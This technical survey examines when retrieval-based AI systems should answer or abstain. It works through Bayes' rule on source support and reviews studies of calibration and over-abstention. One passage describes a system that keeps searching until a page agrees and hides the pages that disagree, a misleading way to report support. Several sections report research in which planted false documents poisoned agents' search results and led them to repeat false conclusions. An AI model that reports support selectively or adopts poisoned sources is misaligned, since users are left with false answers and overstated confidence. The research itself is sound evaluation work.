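| 50% | 630 | 150 | 81% |
| 70% | 630 | 210 | 75% |
| 90% | 630 | 270 | 70% |

In the last row, right and wrong answers find support equally often, so finding support leaves the chance that the answer is correct unchanged at 70%. With an error penalty of 3, the system needs a 75% chance of being correct, so it should answer because of support only if *b* is at most 70%. With a penalty of 9, *b* must be at most about 23%.

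The probability that the answer was correct before considering the source also matters. If correct answers are nine times as likely as wrong ones to have support, finding support raises a 70% chance of being correct to 95%, but raises a 20% chance to only 69%. A weak guess about an obscure question can therefore have good support and still fall below a 75% threshold.

Data from Walters and colleagues give a rough estimate of *a* and *b*. They asked models about facts that had changed after the models were trained, so that each question had an outdated answer and a current one, and checked whether the cited page contradicted the answer given. On open questions that asked for a source, the page contradicted the answer in 6 of 694 citations for current answers and in 27 of 33 for outdated ones. If we count a page as support whenever it doesn't contradict the answer, *a* is about 99% and *b*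 about 18%. Such support would raise a 70% chance of being correct to about 93%. Because there were only 33 citations for outdated answers, the true *b* could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 34%, which would put the raised chance between 96% and 87%.

That is strong evidence, but it comes from comparing each answer with the cited page. An unchecked citation is much weaker evidence, since most of the outdated answers also had one. The comparison would also have missed the error about PayPal, because the cited page was itself out of date.

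The estimate also doesn't apply to systems that faithfully copy their answers from whatever page they find. Nearly every answer from such a system has support, so *a* and *b* are both close to 100% and support is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. An answer is then as likely to be correct as the page it was copied from.

### Searching until a page agrees

A system can raise *b* by searching until it finds a page that agrees with its answer. Suppose that each page has a 10% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer and a 90% chance of agreeing with a correct one, independently of the other pages. If the system checks pages one at a time, stops at the first that agrees, and reports only that page, then the share of wrong answers that have found support after up to *n* pages is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

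| Most pages the system will try | Wrong answers that find support | Chance that a supported answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 85% |
| 10 | 65% | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 73% |

In every row, the user sees an answer and one page that supports it. The rows differ in how many pages failed to agree, which the system leaves out. If it reported that one of ten pages agreed, the user should conclude that the answer is almost certainly wrong, because about nine would have agreed with a correct answer.

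A system that must find support before it answers, and can search without limit, may keep searching until it finds a page that supports a wrong answer. It can avoid this by fixing the number of pages in advance or by counting the pages that disagree. It should also check whether the pages that agree were copied from one another, because copies add no further evidence that the answer is true.

The way users ask may cause the same bias. Vykopal and colleagues asked the assistants about each claim twice, once as a fact-checker and once as someone who believed it. GPT-4o took 1.8% of its rated citations from non-credible sources for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer. The difference is within the margin of error, and Perplexity showed no such increase, so the effect is small if it exists.

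### GopherCite and TruthfulQA

Developers have known since at least 2022 that supported answers can be false. That year, Menick and colleagues described GopherCite, a system built on a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind. It searched Google and supported each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. On a set of ordinary factual questions, human raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. GopherCite could also decline to answer, based on a score from a second model trained to predict the raters' judgments. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, raters judged about 90% of its remaining answers both plausible and supported.

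On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When they assessed the same answers without the quotations, against lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

These figures put limits on the quantities in Bayes' rule. Of all the answers, 22.4% were truthful. Even if all of those were supported, at most 38% of the supported answers were truthful. At least 48% of the untruthful answers had support, so *b* was about a half or more.

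GopherCite sometimes quoted a source that seemed to support a false answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters had been told to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it to be false, but they did not mark these answers as unsupported, apparently because the quotations fitted so well.

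Menick and colleagues explain why such questions are hard for any system that must quote a source. Hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so the system has little or nothing to quote for the true answer. By contrast, many pages debunk the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, and GopherCite found a good source and answered that question correctly. If true answers are harder to support than false ones, *a* is lower than *b*, and finding support should reduce confidence in an answer.

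TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit false answers, so the 38% is weak evidence about questions such as when a bridge opened. But the result does show that a high score for support on one kind of question doesn't guarantee that supported answers to another kind are true.

### Will a system abstain when its source is wrong?

GopherCite's developers did not test whether it would decline when it had a convincing false source. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this for three small models with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It pairs each question with five passages, under four conditions:

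- **Supportive:** all five are passages known to provide the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three provide the answer, and two look relevant but lack it.
- **Missing:** all five look relevant but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage contains a wrong answer that Setiawan substituted for the right one, and the other four contain no answer.

In one case, the question is who sang a certain song, and the original passage names Tami Lynn, born in New Orleans in 1942. The misleading version replaces "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and still reads smoothly. The model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two.

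Setiawan compared five policies. Three are prompts: one that doesn't mention abstention, one that tells the model to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and one that also asks it to reason about this step by step. The other two add a check for conflict between the passages and the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. The model answers once with the passages and once without them. If it has no answer from memory, or reports less than 50% confidence in that answer, the system ignores memory and keeps the result obtained with the passages. Otherwise, one version abstains when the two answers differ. The other abstains when a separate program trained to detect contradictions between texts finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

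| Policy | Misleading questions answered | Supportive questions answered | Known correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Look for a contradiction in the passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

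The last column measures over-abstention with supportive passages, on questions that the model gets right under the second policy.

When the answer was missing, the explicit instruction limited the models to answering at most 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were correct, and most of the rest were other mistakes.

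Not all of this is due to poor reasoning. The model is instructed to judge whether the context has enough information, and a misleading passage does have enough, so a model that answers has roughly followed its instructions. Nothing in the other passages contradicts the false one, and a human reader who had never heard of Tami Lynn would have no reason to doubt that the answer was Anne Archer. If only one passage in a hundred were false, a designer would usually want the system to answer from the passages.

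To do better, a system needs information from outside the passages. The two conflict checks use the model's memory, which is a poor source in these models. Without passages, they could answer only 12% of the misleading-condition questions correctly. When a model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, the check withholds a correct answer, which helps to explain the heavy over-abstention. The checks also miss errors that appear in both the model's memory and the misleading passage, because the two don't conflict.

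### Larger models and research agents

The models in GRAB-RAG have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Two studies from July 2026 tested much more capable models on harder tasks and found that one false document was often enough to mislead them.

*DRNOISE* (2026) consists of 100 questions about invented business records. In one, the user asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but an agent can work it out in two separate ways, for instance by combining certificate dates with delivery logs. The researchers then added one false document, such as a short trade review that names the wrong supplier, and left the true records in place.

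With the false document, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. Unlike the models in GRAB-RAG, which had no true passage to compare with the false one, these agents could have refuted the false document. In every run with GPT-5.4, the agent retrieved both the false document and at least one of the true records. It then tended to stop searching early. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

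When the researchers put all the records and the false document directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, so lack of ability was not the main problem. The source's apparent standing had some effect on whether the model adopted the planted answer. Among the questions it had solved without the false document, it adopted that answer 84% of the time when it came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post that hedged its claim. A general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy from 12% to 28% in a single run. A more specific instruction to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67%, but its writer knew what kind of trap to expect.

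*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source research agents on realistic research tasks instead of invented records. The researchers wrote documents that argued for a false conclusion and added them to the agents' search results. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding five raised the rate only slightly, to 58.3%. The documents' presentation mattered more than their number. With three documents, the rate was 61% when they looked like scientific papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

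They also gave false documents to Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. Its rate was 54% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions and 8% for those attributed to obscure ones. However, the researchers had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which the product may treat as more reliable than web pages.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading, and the three models that powered the research agents were among the five. So the same models that recognized the documents as false when asked directly often adopted their conclusions when they found them during a longer task. Even when an extra agent checked the finished report claim by claim, between 20% and 58% of reports still contained the false conclusion, depending on the model. That agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false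 document again and treat it as confirmation.

Another possible remedy is to make the model rely more on its memory. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) first told models to put the facts ahead of the supplied text. They then added a method that compares what the model would write from the text alone with what it would write from memory alone, and shifts its wording towards whichever looks more reliable. Adding this method while keeping the same prompt raised accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points on questions with misleading context, but the text in those tests was always wrong. When a fact has changed since the model's training, such as the name of PayPal's chief executive, the text is often right and the model's memory is out of date.

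### How often real sources mislead

In all of these experiments, someone planted the false document, so the results show what can happen after a system encounters a convincing falsehood, but not how often it encounters one. Vykopal and colleagues come closer to measuring how often, because they studied ordinary web searches. They collected 100 claims from fact-checking organizations, on topics such as health, climate change and US politics, and presented each to the assistants in several ways. They then looked up each cited website in a database of media ratings and used a language model to judge whether the sources supported each statement.

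| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Statements supported by any cited source | Conversations that cited disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 85% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 74% | 4% |

Non-credible sites are a small share of all citations, even on topics chosen because they attract misinformation, but users encounter them more often than that share suggests. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation source despite the low rate per citation. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, about 60% of the statements in that response relied on such sources.

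These ratings apply to whole websites, so an outdated article on PayPal's site would probably count in the assistant's favor. Filtering out propaganda outlets is useful, but it will not catch an outdated page on a good site.

Disagreement between sources is more common than disinformation. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. If a question has one correct answer and two sources give different answers, both answers have support but at least one is wrong, so the system can't choose between them based on support alone.

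Sources can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) distinguishes conflicts due to outdated information or misinformation from differences of opinion or research findings, and from sources that merely complement each other. The system should prefer the newer source if a fact has changed, and report both sides if researchers disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) provides real search results in which people have labelled the type of conflict, so that developers can test whether a system responds suitably.

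Estimates of how common such conflicts are depend on how researchers look for them. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) describes natural examples as scarce, which is why many earlier test sets relied on machine-generated falsehoods. *From Evidence to Judgment* took about half of its outdated-information cases from old versions of Wikipedia articles because web searches did not reliably find facts that had since changed. Error rates from tests with planted documents are therefore closer to a worst case, which an attacker could bring about, than to an estimate of how often a search assistant misleads its users.

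### The case for relying on support

*MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Giving the models the underlying studies raised scores by about 9% for Gemini Flash 2.5 and by more than 40% for Google's smaller Gemma models. But when the material contained planted misinformation, every model included it in its conclusions. Because the models readily use what they read, the quality of the material determines whether it helps or harms their answers.

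The best argument for requiring a supporting source is that people can check whether it supports the answer. If a supported answer is false, the error is in a particular document, which someone can correct, date or remove. An error stored in a model's parameters is much harder to find and fix.

The argument is stronger still for a vetted collection, such as a company's current policies or a hospital's approved guidelines. If the documents are correct, they will rarely seem to support a wrong answer unless someone misreads them, so *b* is low. The experiments are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 answered all 100 *DRNOISE* questions correctly when the prompt contained every true record and no false documents. *IRB* (2026) found that all the models it tested performed well when the search returned the right documents, and concluded that developers should concentrate on improving the search.

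*IRB* also found that models that could answer correctly without the search results tended to keep their answer when the results were wrong. This seems more reassuring than the results above, but it applies only to questions a model can already answer. The companies in *DRNOISE* were fictional, so models had no earlier information about them, and the small models in GRAB-RAG could answer few of the questions on their own.

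Training a model to stick to its sources doesn't have to make it less accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models on questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. They rewarded correct answers, correct citations and reasoning that the documents supported. On one test set, a model with seven billion parameters went from 36% to 53% correct, while the share of its responses with faithful reasoning rose from 58% to 84%. This shows that accuracy and faithfulness can improve together when the documents contain the right answers, but the greater faithfulness may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the training also rewarded correct answers directly.

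Vetting sources has drawbacks. Menick and colleagues note that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list of approved sources could cover every claim a user might ask about. Someone also has to keep the collection up to date. A smaller collection usually covers fewer questions, so a developer may reasonably accept a few unreliable sources to answer more of them.

Vetting sources reduces the errors that a check for support can't catch. Suppose a system takes its answers from a handbook in which 98% of the statements are correct, and misreads the text 5% of the time, always with a wrong result. About 93% of its answers are correct. A perfect check for support would remove the misreadings and raise that to 98%, which justifies answering at any error penalty up to 49. If the system used a collection in which only 80% of the statements were correct, the same check would raise its accuracy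 from 76% to 80%, which justifies answering only at penalties up to 4.

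## Does a missing source make an answer likely to be wrong?

A system that declines whenever it lacks support relies on the inference that an answer found in no source is probably wrong. The strength of this inference depends mainly on how thorough the search was. If a railway's complete timetable lists no 6:15 train, there is almost certainly no such train. But if three web pages about a town don't mention when its library opened, that is almost no evidence about whether it opened in 1911.

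Bayes' rule covers this case too. With *p*, *a* and *b* as before, the chance that an unsupported answer is correct is

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

If 1,000 answers each have a 70% chance of being correct, about 300 will be wrong. If sources support 10% of those, about 270 wrong answers will have no support.

| Share of correct answers that find support (*a*) | Correct answers without support | Wrong answers without support | Chance that an unsupported answer is correct |
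|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 270 | 3% |
| 90% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 60% | 280 | 270 | 51% |
| 30% | 490 | 270 | 64% |

At an error penalty of 1, the system should decline unsupported answers in the first two rows and give them in the last two. The decision also depends on how likely the answer was to be correct before the search. If that chance was 95% and *a* is 60%, failing to find support lowers it only to 89%.

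### Correct answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues measured how often models are right when the retrieved text does not settle the question. They used four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. The questions came from three public sets:

- **FreshQA:** 452 questions about facts that may change, with web pages that people had picked because they should contain the answer.
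- **Musique:** 500 questions that each require combining two to four facts, with 20 text snippets per question.
- **HotpotQA:** 500 questions about Wikipedia content, with the five passages that a search ranked highest.

An automatic rater then labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient. In Musique, it labelled 55% insufficient.

The leading models still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context, despite instructions to rely solely on the search results. These percentages count declined questions as not correct, so the models' accuracy on the questions they did answer was higher.

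Joren and colleagues read through such cases and list eight explanations. Three involve luck, because the question had a yes-or-no answer, offered only a few options, or was ambiguous and the model happened to pick the intended meaning. In two more, the context supplied part of a chain of facts and the model completed it. One question, for example, asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to supply those itself. The sixth explanation is that the question needed many steps, such as comparing lists of cycling races and winners year by year, but the model completed them anyway. The seventh is that the model had learned the whole answer in training, and the eighth is a labelling mistake.

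Labelling mistakes probably explain only a few of the correct answers given with insufficient context. The rater's scores on the 115 hand-labelled cases imply that 4 of the 53 contexts it labelled insufficient were sufficient. Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. But models also correctly answered many questions they had got wrong without any documents, so insufficient context can still help. Joren and colleagues therefore consider it heavy-handed to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, and instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence.

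The documents also made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident. Some of the drop is desirable, though, because the documents often contained the answer. And a model that declines every question is probably doing so because of its prompt more than its uncertainty about each answer. All of the questions had answers, so the figures can't show whether a model declines when nobody could expect it to know.

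### Newer models

All four of those models are now old. *IRB*, a test from February 2026, used somewhat newer ones, and its search sometimes failed to return all the documents a question was based on. The last two columns below can be calculated from the first three.

| Model, when the search failed | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Score per 100 questions at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
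| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 75% | +1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 75% | −1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% | 55% | −55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 18.3% | 52.0% | 62% | −25 |

At a penalty of 3, GPT-5 scored almost exactly the same by answering as it would have by declining, while GPT-4.1 would have scored much higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 1, declining would have lowered GPT-5's score by 37 points per 100 questions.

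These figures probably overstate how well the models answer when a source is missing, because a search that misses one of the listed documents may still return another that contains the answer. GPT-5 correctly answered 54% of the ordinary questions that it had failed without documents and for which the search then missed a listed document. This is hard to explain unless the other retrieved documents helped.

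In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoid this problem by including questions that a model should not be able to answer from either the documents or its memory. Their documents are pages from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of their 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in those pages and 300 concern things the wiki added later, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 set-ups in all.

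When these models answered the 300 questions without documents, only 8% to 27% of their attempted answers were correct, depending on the model family. Thakur and colleagues attribute the correct answers to guesses based on how older items work. A missing source is therefore much stronger evidence of error when the model also could not have learned the answer in training. A system that checks only its documents can't distinguish this case from the Shakespeare case.

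Retrieval also had the opposite effect from the one it had on the 2024 models. With five passages instead of no documents, the models were better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. On average, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model admitted that it lacked the answer rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the share of answerable questions that it attempted rose from 90.6% to 97.3%.

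More searching undid part of this gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, the 56.4% fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One question concerned the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly declined after one search. After more searches, it found a page about the older Magma Cube, treated the two as the same, and described the Magma Cube instead. *IRB* contains a similar result for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, which gave more correct and more wrong answers as the number of documents grew.

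Models also sometimes denied that an item existed because their sources didn't mention it, a mistake that a count of answers and abstentions can hide. Asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore provide 0 points. The armor is in the game and provides 4 points, but the model relied on an old set of pages that didn't include it. With five passages, such denials made up 13.8% of the replies to unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues count them as failures because a model that doesn't know about an item has no grounds to rule it out.

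### Irrelevant documents and refusal training

A failed search can also change the model's answer, because it usually returns irrelevant documents. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in open models with about seven billion parameters, using Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones. They distinguish four states, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it. The model should decline only when neither is true. To find out what a model knew, they sampled its answers repeatedly and sorted the questions into highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. They expected it to answer questions in the first two groups unaided.

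They then measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They took 16 answers to each question and, in one of their methods, used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25.

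| Documents in the prompt | Brier score, English | Brier score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

One relevant document among ten was enough to improve the scores greatly, partly because the questions became easy. A model that is always fully confident and right 97% of the time also scores 0.03. The scores leave out questions that the model declined to answer.

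Without documents, Qwen declined none of the questions that it should have been able to answer, and got 78% of them right. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined 36%, answered 50% wrongly and got only about 14% right. So for this model, an answer without support was likely to be wrong largely because of the irrelevant documents. GPT-5 was affected far less. In *IRB*, when the search failed, it still got 88% of the ordinary questions right that it had answered correctly without documents.

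Zhou and colleagues reduced this damage by comparing Qwen's uncertainty with and without the documents, and applying a refusal threshold only if the comparison suggested that the model lacked the answer. Qwen declined 28% of known questions under this method, down from 77% with one fixed threshold for every question. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 44% to 52%.

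They also tried two kinds of refusal training. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning places documents in the training prompts. In one version, all the documents are irrelevant, and the model learns to answer if it knows the answer and otherwise decline. In another, they are all relevant, and the model learns always to answer.

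| Training | Known questions declined, ten irrelevant documents | Correct or rightly declined, ten irrelevant documents | Correct, one relevant document among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 29% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 68% | 46% | 79% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27% | 62% | 64% |
| In-context, relevant documents | 0% | 40% | 83% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-abstention. Training with irrelevant documents gave the best results when the search failed and the worst when it succeeded, because the model kept declining questions whose answers were in the prompt. None of the trained versions matched the original model when a relevant document was present, so a developer should know how often the search fails before choosing a trained version.

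### Three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested the same choice in commercial products. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded all the pages into three retrieval products. For 18 questions, the page did not contain the answer, and a check found it nowhere else in the collection. They kept these questions to test whether the products decline when they should. They asked each product every question three times, so the 18 questions gave 54 trials per product.

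| Product and underlying model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Unanswerable trials answered | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

The products were about equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in when they declined. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three. They disclosed this, published their records, and did not rank their own product first. The sample of eighteen questions is small. It is enough to distinguish Google's product from the other two, but not OpenAI's from CustomGPT.ai's, which differed by one question.

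Across the three products, 45 of the 74 answers without a source were correct, or 61%. The correct answers came from the models' memory, according to Do Rosario and colleagues. The estimate is rough because the three attempts at each question mostly gave the same result. If about 11 of the 18 answers from Google's product were correct, its true rate on such questions could plausibly be from 39% to 80%. For comparison, GPT-5.4 without any documents got 34% of its answers right over the full set.

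The products also had different instructions. Those from OpenAI and Google received a prompt that told them to rely on the collection and decline otherwise, but Google's almost never declined. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a prompt, yet its product declined most often. On questions whose answers were in the collection, it declined 289 times, or about one in ten. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations, and the product can't distinguish a source that the search missed from one that doesn't exist.

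### Strict grounding or use of memory

Do Rosario and colleagues treat the 45 correct answers as breaches. They deducted 4 points, the same penalty as for an error, for any answer to the 18 questions, even a correct one. Penalizing correct answers can change which product looks better. With a penalty of 9, Google's product comes last under their rule, with 0.59 points per question against 0.65 for CustomGPT.ai's. If correct answers from memory earned the usual point, Google's would come second, with 0.70 against 0.67.

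Commey shares their position, strict grounding, which requires every answer to come from the supplied documents, where users can check it. Do Rosario and colleagues add that a system which fills gaps from memory will invent answers about contracts or medical records, because its memory holds nothing useful about them. They did not test private documents, but two other studies used questions about people or things that don't appear in the documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 17 of 35 models made up answers to more than a quarter of such questions, even with the shortest documents and the models' best settings. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found the same problem in a simulated world of documents.

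However, models may not treat private facts quite as they treat public ones. *MemoReason* (2026) found a hint, short of statistical significance, that models are more willing to answer without evidence when a document is about real things rather than fictitious ones. Some models may decline more readily when they recognize nothing.

The case for letting models answer from memory is that restricting them to sources makes them decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues told six open models to answer only from the supplied text. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When they could use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The test exaggerates the problem because each model saw a single passage, which was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, although real searches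 can also miss the right passage.

Much of this dispute is about the value, *v*, of a correct answer without a source, on a scale where a correct answer with a source is worth 1. The system should give an unsupported answer if its chance of being correct is at least *L*/(*v* + *L*). At *L* = 3, the threshold is 75% if *v* is 1, 86% if *v* is a half, and 100% if *v* is 0. Strict grounding amounts to setting *v* at 0 or below.

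The value *v* is close to 0 when the question is about the documents themselves. If a tenant asks what notice period their lease requires, the usual period in such leases doesn't answer the question, even if it happens to match. The same goes for a lawyer who needs a citation or an employee who asks about company policy. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test for workplace systems, checks whether a model declines when the text lacks the answer. Strict grounding also makes sense for facts that change often, because the model's memory may be out of date, so *p* is low. Answering from memory makes more sense for stable public facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and for questions where the user can easily check the answer or loses little if it is wrong.

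A system can also answer from memory and say so: "The documents you supplied do not name the author. From general knowledge, it is William Shakespeare." The user still gets the answer and learns that the documents don't contain it. A label like this may reduce the harm from an error, because it prompts the user to check the answer before relying on it. If the label lowered *L* from 3 to 1, the threshold for a user who values the answer fully would fall from 75% to 50%.

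That benefit depends on users noticing the label and on any program that passes the answer along keeping it. The label must also correctly identify where the answer came from, which is doubtful when models choose an answer first and add citations afterwards. And a label doesn't correct an invented clause in a lease, so a developer should allow labelled answers only on subjects where tests have shown the model's memory to be accurate.

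Existing tests would score them differently. The instructions for the automatic judge in *EnterpriseRAG* count a reply as a refusal if it explicitly says it cannot answer from the supplied text, so the Shakespeare reply might pass. It would lose 4 points under the rule of Do Rosario and colleagues.

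## Estimating the chance that an answer is right

Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is correct, which a system can only estimate. The system can look at how closely the retrieved passages match the question or whether they imply the answer. It can also have the model rate its own answer or answer the same question several times. None of these signals is a reliable probability to begin with, so a developer has to check them against known results before comparing them with the threshold *t*.

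### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

If a confidence score is calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. A score ranks well if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer is calibrated, but its scores don't help to choose which answers to withhold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this distinction to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

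The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, rewards both properties with a lower score. Here it is for four made-up answers:

| Stated confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Correct | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | Wrong | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | Correct | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 30% | Wrong | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 a system would get by stating 50% every time. Most of the total comes from the wrong answer that the system gave an 80% chance of being right. If it had stated 40% for that answer, its score would have been 0.105.

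The AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The four answers above form four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A system can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or by being modest. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being correct and the system reports *p*, the expected score is

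*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when the system reports *q*. The second term does not depend on the report. It is largest when *q* is 50%, so Brier scores from an easy test and a hard test are not comparable.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions without documents. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would get by being certain of every answer and wrong about 37% of the time.

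A model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still be useful for ranking its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, and its Brier score was 0.351. Its estimates still had an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 3 of the 61 conjectures it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it rated higher. *BrowseConf* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that search the web. Answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right at most 53% of the time, but answers below 70% were almost never right.

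The usual remedy is recalibration. The developer tests the system on questions with known answers and replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct. For the conjectures, a stated 80–89% would become three out of eight, or 38%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability. Recalibration can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if both received the same score, so poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration.

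### Signals from the passages

The signal that takes the least computation is the similarity between the question and the best passage. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts on similar subjects have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

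Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, built an assistant for US tax documents that abstains when the best passage's similarity to the question is below a fixed value. The similarity was above 0.55 for most questions that the documents could answer. The assistant abstained on 88% of the questions that they couldn't answer, but the whole test had only 55 questions. Shanivendra calls similarity a coarse signal because it mainly shows whether a passage is on the right subject. For example, a page about last year's tax allowance would score almost the same as a page about this year's.

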